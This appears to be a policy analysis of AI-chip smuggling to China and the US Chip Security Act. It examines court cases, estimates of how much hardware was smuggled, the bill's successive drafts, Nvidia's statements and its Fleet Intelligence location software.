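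| Cotton and Huizenga, March 2026 | Texas, Florida, New York, Singapore | Reporting on Megaspeed | Unnamed official on DeepSeek; two Commerce officials | Chip Security Act, with some provisions applied early |
| FDD, March 2026 | New York, Florida, Texas | None on diversion | None | Due-diligence laws; more money for BIS |
| FDD Action, March 2026 | None | Reuters; Financial Times | None apart from the official behind the Reuters report | Chip Security Act |
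| Moolenaar, April 2026 | New York | Range of estimates | None on diversion | Legislation, not named |
| Dorsey, May 2026 | New York | None | General reference to the Justice Department | Chip Security Act |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, undated | None of the six cases | Estimates of chips smuggled | Kessler and a White House adviser | Chip Security Act |
| CSIS, undated | None | Analysts' estimates | None on diversion | Stronger BIS; technical review; voluntary verification |

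None of them cited a published intelligence assessment. The closest was the claim about DeepSeek, which Huizenga and FDD Action attributed to Reuters and the letter to Lutnick attributed to a US official. All three relied on the same story, so their agreement does not strengthen the claim.

By November 2026 the bill's supporters had a newer example, Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that senators promoting related chip bills cited it. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Eastland quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying in December that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

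### The argument in five steps

Together, the supporters' statements amount to this argument:

1. Smugglers divert AI chips to China on a large scale.
2. Licences and inspections cannot show where chips are after delivery.
3. Prosecution comes too late.
4. Location verification would reveal diversion.
5. The government should therefore require location verification.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a mandate would be worth its cost and do more good than spending the same effort on inspectors and investigators. CSIS disputes this. Nvidia disputes the claim about scale, and in October 2026 called the diversion found so far "insignificant", according to Infobae. The court cases provide the most direct evidence on inspections and delay.

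### What the staged inspections prove

A licence is weak evidence of where a chip will be a year later, and the defendants in the charged cases allegedly avoided licensing altogether. Inspections are therefore the main official way to find a chip after delivery, and the Supermicro case seems to show that smugglers can defeat them.

The details of the Supermicro case make the argument for a mandate less clear. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, the manufacturer's compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly managed the auditors' access with Company-1's executives, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was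 buying.

Almost any inspection would fail under those conditions. The people under inspection had enough warning to set out thousands of replicas, and they helped choose the inspectors. They also evidently expected the inspectors to rely on labels and stickers. An inspector who arrived unannounced, opened boxes at random and switched on the servers would have found that the replicas did not work. A genuine chip can also produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of its identity that a sticker cannot imitate. Rehman, who writes as a non-expert, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice because people will otherwise move the evidence.

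There were also few checks. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a single Commerce Department inspection of a customer that spent $2.5 billion in two years, and it came about seven months after the spring 2025 shipments. The Justice Department mentioned no official visits to foreign buyers when it announced the Florida, Texas and first California cases.

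Ordinary checks did much better in the case of Zheng, Kelly and English. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, English ordered 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company in October 2023. He certified that they were not bound for China and paid more than $20 million in advance. During a compliance review, the seller noticed that Zheng's company was based in China and remarked that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied on the emails. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The sale never went through, and neither did an order for another 500 servers in April 2024. If the allegations are true, these checks probably kept 600 servers with controlled chips out of China.

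Those checks took place before delivery, so they do not show that officials can find a chip afterwards. Even after a well-designed inspection, the owner can send the server to China the following week. More frequent visits would narrow the gap but require more labour. These limits of inspection are a better reason to want location data than the hair dryer incident is.

If the dummy servers prove that inspections cannot work, that is also a problem for the Chip Security Act, because the House committee's version accepts on-site audits. A chipmaker could then comply with the law through audits and learn nothing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents the audit option as an advantage, since some data centres have no outside connection through which a chip could report. That defence assumes that well-designed inspections can work.

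### How long prosecutors took

Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan, praised investigators for their "swift action" in the Supermicro case. The table shows the time from the shipments to the arrest, charge or plea in each case.

| Case | Alleged or admitted shipments | First known charge, arrest or plea | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Yang | October 2022 to July 2025, including one in December 2024 | Arrests, August 2025 | Up to 34; about 8 for the December 2024 shipment |
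| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | October 2024 to January 2025 | Arrests, 19 November 2025 | 10 to 13 |
| Hsu and Hao Global | October 2024 to May 2025 | Pleas, 10 October 2025 | 5 to 12 |
| Gong and Yuan | Export dates not identified; agents seized a shipment in Atlanta in February 2025 | Arrests, 28 November and 3 December 2025 | 9 to 10 from the seizure |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun | Late April to mid-May 2025 | Indictment, 17 March 2026 | 10 to 11 |
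| Zheng, Kelly and English | None; orders in October 2023 and April 2024 failed | Complaints, 20 March 2026 | 29 and 23 from the orders |
| Lui | Dates not identified | Arrest, 1 October 2026 | Unknown |

Most of the gaps fall between five and 13 months, but the purchases in the first California case began about two years before the arrests. ALX Solutions bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro between August 2023 and July 2024, declaring that the customers were in Singapore and Japan, according to Devdiscourse's *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips*. Agents arrested the company's owners 13 months after the last purchase. The table also leaves out undiscovered schemes, so it probably makes enforcement look faster than it is.

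Any arrest comes too late for the chips already in China. The 400 A100s in the Florida case would still have been there if agents had arrested the sellers a week after the last shipment. But prosecution can also stop a group's next shipment and discourage other smugglers, and for those purposes the delay matters. Company-1 bought an average of just over $100 million of servers a month in 2024 and 2025, so a warning even three months earlier could have kept it from getting a lot of hardware.

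Location data could shorten the time it takes to discover a scheme, but much of the delay comes later. In the Texas case, nine or ten months passed between the seizure in Atlanta and the arrests of Gong and Yuan. Prosecutors need messages, bank records and witnesses to prove intent, and a chip's location provides none of these. Other records can also give an early warning. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* (2025), ALX Solutions received no money from the companies to which it officially exported goods, but was paid by companies in Hong Kong and China. One payment was for $1 million in January 2024, 19 months before the arrests in that case.

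### Unenforceable, under-enforced, or cheaper to enforce

Supporters of the bill often move between three claims that need different evidence. The strongest is that export licensing is unenforceable without location data, however much the government spends. FDD Action comes close to this when it says that BIS cannot keep up without new technology. The prosecutions do not establish this claim, because agents found these schemes and intercepted some of the chips in Florida and Texas. Proving it would require evidence that large-scale diversion continued after the government had paid for frequent, unannounced inspections, which it has not yet done.

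Burnham makes a second claim, that the government under-enforces rules that could work. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), he praises the country's "strong export control laws" but blames a failure to back them with "serious enforcement". He notes that the federal government spent $122 million on policing export controls in 2025, about a twentieth of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case. Huizenga made a similar complaint in the February remarks promoting his bill. He said that the administration had requested a 77% increase in BIS's budget and the House had supported it, but the Senate agreed to only 23%. The single Commerce Department visit to Company-1 fits this explanation well. If it is right, the direct remedy is more money and staff, and location verification is one of several things a larger budget could fund.

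The third claim is only that location data would make enforcement more efficient. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues similarly that BIS could then "focus its limited resources". This can be true even if the licensing system works and the tracking method is imperfect, because an inspector with 100 sites to cover would still have a better idea of which to visit first.

CSIS opposes the mandate, but its cost estimates support this case. It estimates that a suitable firmware update would cost under $1 million, and that 100 to 500 trusted servers around the world would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about a tenth of what the government spent on policing export controls in 2025. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that having chips signal their position was the cheapest of the options in the bill, according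 to Infobae. But CSIS expects companies to also pay for audits, compliance work and incident response, and BIS agents would have to spend time on false alarms.

Even if location data saves money, companies might provide it without a law. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia announced this days before Huang was due to testify in Congress, and the software requirement covers only some of its customers.

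## What the cases show about the scale of smuggling

The guilty pleas prove that AI chips are smuggled to China, but the court record is a poor guide to how many. Supporters of the Chip Security Act base their case on the claim that the smuggling is large-scale.

### Why more cases need not mean more smuggling

The number of chips in the charged cases depends on how many chips smugglers moved, what share of them investigators detected, and how many of those detections led to charges that prosecutors thought they could prove. If smugglers moved 100,000 chips in each of two years, and the share that led to charges rose from 5% to 10%, the number of chips in the charged cases would double even though smuggling had not grown.

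Both enforcement and smuggling probably increased. The technology analyst Gregory Allen told Congress in written testimony that, according to industry sources, large-scale H100 smuggling was under way by early 2024. The first arrests came in August 2025, so part of the jump in cases was enforcement catching up with earlier smuggling. But the research group Epoch AI estimates that smuggling also grew, from about 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) attributes this growth partly to the US restriction of the H20 in April 2025, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to use the black market.

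A new law can produce new smuggling cases. In 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to move advanced American AI chips through the country, which gave customs officers a new reason to stop shipments. In June 2026 officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers that smugglers had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. They seized another 30 in October.

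The American cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Prosecutors can most easily reach schemes with sellers, warehouses or executives in the United States. The servers that Malaysia seized in October were on their way from one Asian country to another, and officials linked them to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts (Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026)). Large orders also attract more attention than small ones. The press investigations that Epoch AI reviewed found dozens of sellers in China, many of whom handled only dozens of chips a month, and such trade could continue for years without an American indictment.

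### How much of the charged hardware reached China

Headline values in the cases often include chips that agents stopped or that buyers never received. In Texas, Hsu admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth. Covering Katy News reports that he and his company paid $53 million for chips and that prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth reached China, less than a third of the headline figure. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, reports that 1,776 H100s arrived. Together, the two figures imply a price of about $28,000 a chip, which is consistent with the roughly $25,000 in other H100 deals Epoch AI lists. This $50 million is separate from the similar sums that Hsu received from China and that agents seized across the whole investigation.

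The gap is wider in the Supermicro case, where prosecutors value the spring 2025 diversions at $510 million or more and the purchases at $2.5 billion. The true total diverted is probably well above $510 million. The indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, alleges that Company-1 could not store or use everything it was buying and that most of the servers it ordered for the defendants went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth was diverted. The number of servers is also unclear. An FBI official referred to "hundreds of servers" in the Justice Department announcement, but the defendants allegedly needed thousands of dummy servers to stand in for machines already in China.

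### Estimates of the total

Advocates of a mandate often quote an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper models two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts and buy in bulk from server builders or chipmakers. CNAS gave each uncertain quantity, such as the number of front companies, a range of plausible values. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random from those ranges many times and records the total each time.

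CNAS's estimate ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of around 140,000. CNAS describes this range as a distribution of possible outcomes, not a sum of confirmed cases. As a partial check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called this data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers can advertise chips they don't have or chips that another seller has also listed.

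The Financial Times figure, at least $1 billion in chips over three months of 2025, is narrower and based on more direct evidence. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (Singh, 2025). Reuters could not verify the finding. The dollar total is an estimate, since the contracts showed shipments "estimated to be more than" $1 billion (Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025)).

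Adding the Financial Times total to the $510 million in the Supermicro case could count the same chips twice. The alleged shipments fell within the three months covered by the newspaper's total, and Supermicro servers appear repeatedly in its account. Epoch AI says that chips can resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, $510 million of servers would sell for $765 million to just over $1 billion. The alleged Supermicro scheme could therefore account for most of the newspaper's total, although nobody has shown that it does.

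Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate is the most detailed. Its median for all smuggling through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would supply the same processing power), and Epoch is 90% confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached that range by combining two estimates. On the export side, it added up the roughly 157,000 chips covered by public allegations, then lowered the total to account for possibly false claims and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively.

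Two entries make up more than four-fifths of the 157,000 chips. Supermicro accounts for about 80,000, which assumes that all $2.5 billion worth of servers was diverted. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under criminal investigation, accounts for 50,000, the difference between the roughly 136,000 GPUs it reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at its sites. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. According to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, the Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026 but cited a risk of diversion, not a finding that it had occurred. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

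The estimates from CNAS, Epoch AI, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk broadly agree. Zakaria put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But he started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and sales largely from CNAS, so an error in those inputs would affect all three estimates.

Customs records offer a separate check on the scale of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. But customs figures for the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons, and an import record does not prove that a server held a controlled chip.

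The closest thing to an official figure is the range Moolenaar cited at the April 2026 hearing (House Select Committee on China). He named no source, and his range resembles the one CNAS published ten months earlier.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled to China, modelled from known cases | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; median about 140,000 |
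| Financial Times, reported by Singh | Sales value of restricted Nvidia chips found in contracts and filings | Three months in spring and summer 2025 | At least $1 billion |
| Epoch AI, model | Processing power smuggled, in H100-equivalents | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million; median 660,000 |
| Epoch AI, trade data | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade | 2024 and 2025 | About $3 billion |
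| Moolenaar | "Illegally obtained chips", source not named | Not stated | Tens of thousands to several hundred thousand |

Even the lower estimates of smuggling could matter for American policy. In CNAS's median estimate, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the AI training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. In Epoch AI's median estimate, they made up about a third of all AI compute in China by the end of 2025. The share is smaller if the total includes foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts that broader total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be 24% of it.

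CNAS recommends location verification partly because it would provide data on the scale of smuggling. This reason applies whether the total turns out to be high or low, but supporters who give it concede that the total is not yet known.

### What share of smuggled chips the charges cover

Dividing the chips in the charged schemes by an estimate of all smuggled chips gives an apparent detection rate. Epoch AI's chip counts for four of the charged schemes total about 83,800: about 80,000 for Supermicro, 1,776 for Hao Global, 1,600 for ALX Solutions and 400 for the Florida group. The total omits Lui's case, for which prosecutors gave a dollar value but no number of chips.

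Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled through 2025 is 466,000, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. The detection rate would be 40% at the low end of that range, 18% at the median and 8% at the high end.

Those rates assume that every Supermicro server Company-1 bought went to China. If only half of them did, the charged total falls to about 43,800 chips. If only the $510 million worth did, and those servers cost about the same per chip as the rest, it falls to about 20,100.

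| Supermicro servers assumed to have reached China | Chips in the four schemes | Low total (211,000) | Middle total (466,000) | High total (1,086,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $510 million worth | 20,100 | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Half of $2.5 billion | 43,800 | 21% | 9% | 4% |
| All $2.5 billion | 83,800 | 40% | 18% | 8% |

The apparent detection rate ranges from 2% to 40%, depending on two unknown numbers. If it is 40%, opponents of a mandate could say that investigators already find a large part of the trade, but if it is 2%, a Commerce Department official would be right to call the known cases the tip of the iceberg.

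The calculation is also partly circular. Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate to estimate undetected smuggling. Influenced by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud, it chose a median of 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. Dividing the charged chips by the resulting total partly returns the assumed rate.

Epoch AI's estimate from the Chinese side avoids this problem because it does not use a detection rate. The estimate ranges from 230,000 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 700,000. The four schemes total about 144,500 H100-equivalents if all the Supermicro servers reached China, so the apparent detection rate is 63% using the low estimate, 21% using the median and 6% using the high estimate. Epoch AI's estimate also relies on guesswork, including an assumption that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom journalists could find.

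A high detection rate would not mean that agents had stopped many chips. The rates above include chips that had already left for China by the time prosecutors brought charges, and Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier sales.

The share is 18% measured in chips or 22% measured in H100-equivalents. Dividing the 83,800 chips by Epoch AI's median of about 660,000 H100-equivalents would give 13%, but that mixes units, and chips differ greatly in computing power. The 400 A100s in the Florida case equal only 126 H100s, while Epoch AI's totals imply that one B200 equals about two and a half H100s.

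Counting servers is no better, because their value varies. Malaysia seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit in June and 30 worth about 50 million in October, so the October servers were worth more than twice as much each, on average. Dollar values also depend on who is selling. On Epoch AI's figures, the Supermicro purchases cost about $31,000 a chip, while the chips in the Financial Times report sold for about $42,000 each.

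### Nvidia's denials and Huang's concession

Nvidia once claimed that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. Its reply to the Financial Times report in July 2025 was more limited. It told Reuters that building data centres with smuggled products was inefficient because it services and supports only authorised ones. Even if smuggling makes little business sense for that reason, some people may still do it.

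By October 2026 Nvidia was calling the diversion found so far "insignificant". After the security firm Lava reportedly identified 32 B300 chips on China Telecom's network, Nvidia also disputed the significance of that finding and said tens of millions of its GPUs were running in approved countries, according to IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips*.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* describes this as his first public acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China. He testified almost a year after prosecutors in Houston announced Hsu's guilty plea.

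Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang blamed the smuggling on a "complicated and vast" supply chain with "sources of leakages" (ABP Live's *'Regretfully, I Do Believe'*). He attributed it to "our customers' customers' customer" and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating.

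In her opening statement, Senator Warren accused Huang of having lied about smuggling when it was already front-page news (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang maintained that his earlier statements about tracking chips had been truthful in context, according to UA.News' *Nvidia CEO says computers are being smuggled into China*. But by his own account, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after Megaspeed resisted its efforts to look into some of the chips. Nvidia therefore had a specific reason for concern more than a year before it called the known diversion insignificant.

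The concession is credible because it went against Nvidia's commercial interest and its previous position. It settles the dispute with Nvidia over whether smuggling occurs, but the reports of the hearing give no figure from Huang for how many chips were smuggled.

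## What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of Congress rewrote the Chip Security Act several times after introducing it in May 2025. The original bill would have required a location verification mechanism for every covered chip sent abroad. Later drafts let the Commerce Department accept audits or a company's own attestations instead.

### The May 2025 bill

The House bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require that covered products be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before they were exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. Senator Cotton's version also set a six-month deadline and gave the Defense Department a role in later studies, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*.

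The House bill defined covered products by the classification numbers that BIS assigns to controlled goods. The main ones are 3A090, for advanced AI chips, and 4A090, for computers containing them. The bill made no exception for chips sold for uses other than AI.

The bill allowed any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism and named no particular method. But the word "outfitted" suggests something built into or attached to the product, which would exclude an inspector's visit.

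Anyone with an export licence "or other authorization" would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was not at the location in the licence application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. The bill contained no waiver.

The bill also left open the possibility of later requiring a kill switch to disable chips remotely, though it did not call for one. Within a year, Commerce would have had to study further mechanisms, including ways to check what a chip was computing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If the Secretary found any of them appropriate, Commerce would have had to require them within another two years.

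### The July 2025 draft substitute

A draft dated 15 July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), marks its changes against the May text. Chips no longer had to be "outfitted with" a mechanism, only "secured by" one, and the draft listed what would count:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories;
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary that it could account for all its chips, if the Secretary was satisfied that it kept continuous and secure control of them;
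- "ping-based" verification, the draft's term for the delay-based method;
- any other mechanism that the Secretary decided could establish a chip's location with significant confidence.

The Chip Security Act would let a company choose among the methods it lists, because the list is joined by "or". A company could therefore comply without its chips ever sending a signal. This choice replaced a technical mandate before the first arrests in August 2025.

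The draft extended the deadline to a year and let the Secretary limit the law to products marketed for AI data centres. It dropped the studies of workload checks and of modifying smuggled chips. Under a new clause, the Act did not direct Commerce to require location hardware on the chip or anything that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would let a chip run only in approved places.

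The draft also introduced a waiver that Commerce could use if foreign chips outside the law's reach undermined its goals. Commerce would first have had to issue a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad. If that did not solve the problem, Commerce could have waived the Act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice.

Huizenga adapted this draft for the previous year's defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) still has a drafter's bracketed question beside the clause on keeping records of exported chips: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

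### The March 2026 committee version

The House Foreign Affairs Committee adopted another substitute version of the bill on 26 March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea (2026), which cites Bloomberg, this version did not require companies to install location tracking or a remote shut-off, and it recognised existing security practices as chip security mechanisms. Commerce would have a year to finish a rule on reporting unauthorised movements and changes of user. The Secretary could waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness, after consulting other agencies.

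Supporters described the same text in stricter terms. FDD Action wrote that AI chips would need location verification mechanisms before export. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Moolenaar credited the bill with "implementing location verification", while Huizenga described it more modestly as "scaling up best security practices". The accounts are compatible only if an audit counts as location verification.

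Reporting was still compulsory. The House China committee said chip manufacturers would have to share credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

### The June 2026 amendment and the defence bill

Huizenga offered a longer version as an amendment to the House defence bill on 28 June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require Commerce to report to Congress on possible mechanisms within 210 days of enactment, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the president signed the law at the end of December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027, the proposed rule in late September and the final rule in late December, about three months after companies saw the proposal.

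The amendment also narrowed what a mechanism has to establish. It must now allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". That term covers countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others the Secretary adds. If a chip licensed for Malaysia turned up in Indonesia, it would have been in the wrong place under the May bill, but the June text requires the mechanism to show only that the chip had not gone to China or another destination of concern. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies, for example stricter ones in Southeast Asia than in Europe.

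The reporting duty now covers more cases than in earlier drafts, but Commerce can now choose whether to impose it. The final rule "may" require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, once the company has had reasonable time to check or repair it. A chip that stopped responding could therefore trigger a report, whereas earlier drafts required credible information that something was wrong.

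| Provision | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | AI chips and computers containing them, by BIS classification | Same, but Commerce may limit it to AI data-centre products | Chips exported for non-AI uses excluded | Data-centre GPUs and similar products; central processors and network switches excluded |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year for the reporting rule | One year, with a proposed rule after 270 days |
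| Methods accepted | Any mechanism "outfitted" to the product that implements location verification | Audits, company certifications, pings or others | Audits and existing security practices among them | Audits, company attestations, pings, others or a combination |
| Duty to report | Licence or authorisation holders, on credible information | Same | Compulsory, on credible information | Optional for Commerce; a failed check could be enough |
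| Waiver | None | If a foreign direct product rule fails; seven days' notice | To protect competitiveness, after consultation | On competitiveness and national security grounds, if existing powers are not enough; 30 days' notice |
| Limits on impairing chips | None | Act does not direct a kill switch, geofencing or location hardware | No remote shut-off required | Act does not direct a kill switch, geofencing or physical changes to hardware |

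The final wording could differ. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House passed its defence bill without provisions comparable to the Senate's chip restrictions. The negotiators may therefore have worked from the Senate's text. On 4 December Eastland reported that the three chip bills in the package had undergone "minimal changes", but the negotiators had not yet released it. By her account, Commerce would have to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. That preserves the choice of methods. Until the text is released, it will not be clear whether the reporting duty is compulsory or how broad the waiver is.

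### Chips already abroad

In both the May bill and the June amendment, the main requirement applies when a chip moves. An H100 already in a Malaysian data centre when the rule took effect would not need a location check until someone reexported it or transferred it within Malaysia. The law would therefore not require location checks on chips already in China, or on most of those installed elsewhere.

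The Act would also let Commerce verify the location and ownership of chips that someone "has exported", and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. Neither power is limited to exports made after the law passes, so both might cover chips exported earlier. The June text excludes chips inside the United States.

### Which clauses fit the smugglers' methods

The clause on records fits the prosecutions best. In the earlier drafts, Commerce could demand information for its record only from holders of a licence or other authorisation. The June amendment extends this to anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export of a chip going abroad. That could include a distributor like the one accused in the Florida case, or the reseller who receives a server in Southeast Asia. But because the Act would not apply to chips inside the United States, Commerce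 might learn nothing about a sale to a front company in Tampa or Houston until the chips left the country.

The June amendment also avoids a gap in the original reporting duty, which depended largely on comparing a chip's location with the one in a licence application. The alleged route in the Lui case needed no licence, so there would have been no application to compare the location with.

The drafts address staged inspections less directly. The July 2025 version expanded the tampering that companies had to report to include attempts to "falsify" a mechanism. An audit counts as a mechanism, so setting out dummy servers for an auditor would have to be reported. But someone would still have to notice the deception, and the June text does not require auditors to arrive unannounced, choose servers at random or check that the servers work. The requirement for "reliable verification" would give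 Commerce grounds to add those conditions to its rule.

Company attestations have a similar weakness. The June amendment accepts them from any entity the Secretary considers reliable, including a foreign one. But the condition for keeping secure control of the chips mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a foreign company would have to prove. Whichever method a company uses, a violation would carry the same penalties as other breaches of the Export Control Reform Act.

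### Whether the technology is ready

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also argued that the technology needed validation "at a global deployment scale" and that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning they have no outside network connection.

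The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that nobody can test a system at global scale while the industry opposes deploying it. It reports working prototypes on H100s and quotes Nvidia as saying software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". For air-gapped sites, it again points to the audit option, or to a company's certification.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately gone further. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Foster has an interest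 in the bill's success and is the only named source for the conversation, but his account fits both Nvidia's earlier statement and what the company did later that month.

The dispute could matter after the bill becomes law, because the May and June texts limit Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. A company that did not want to use pings could argue that they were not feasible in December 2026, though Nvidia's own software would make that argument harder.

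### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced that software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Its technical blog introduced the product in May 2026 as a way to monitor and optimise large groups of GPUs, not as an export-control measure (NVIDIA, 2026). Customers install a program on their servers that sends data such as temperature, power use and location to Nvidia's cloud service but cannot switch off a GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia developed a way to estimate location partly from network delays, the principle behind the bill's ping option.

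Installing Nvidia's monitoring software was optional at first. Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to control smuggling because operators could decline. In early November 2026 Nvidia reportedly made enrolment a condition for Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. The 30 November requirement goes further and covers all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States.

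Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is a large test, but probably less than 1% of the GPUs that Nvidia says are running in approved countries. The company disclosed no penalty for customers that refuse. It also gave no timetable and did not explain how it would verify location during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

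According to TecnoAndroid, the software supports the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but provides attestation only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin. Most of the chips named in the American cases are Hopper or older.

Jacobs wrote that Nvidia could tell if its chips appeared in a forbidden region, but Tom's Hardware reported that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer. The new requirement is meant to let neoclouds and Nvidia show BIS where chips are during its audits. If nobody examines the data between audits, a diverted chip could go unnoticed for months.

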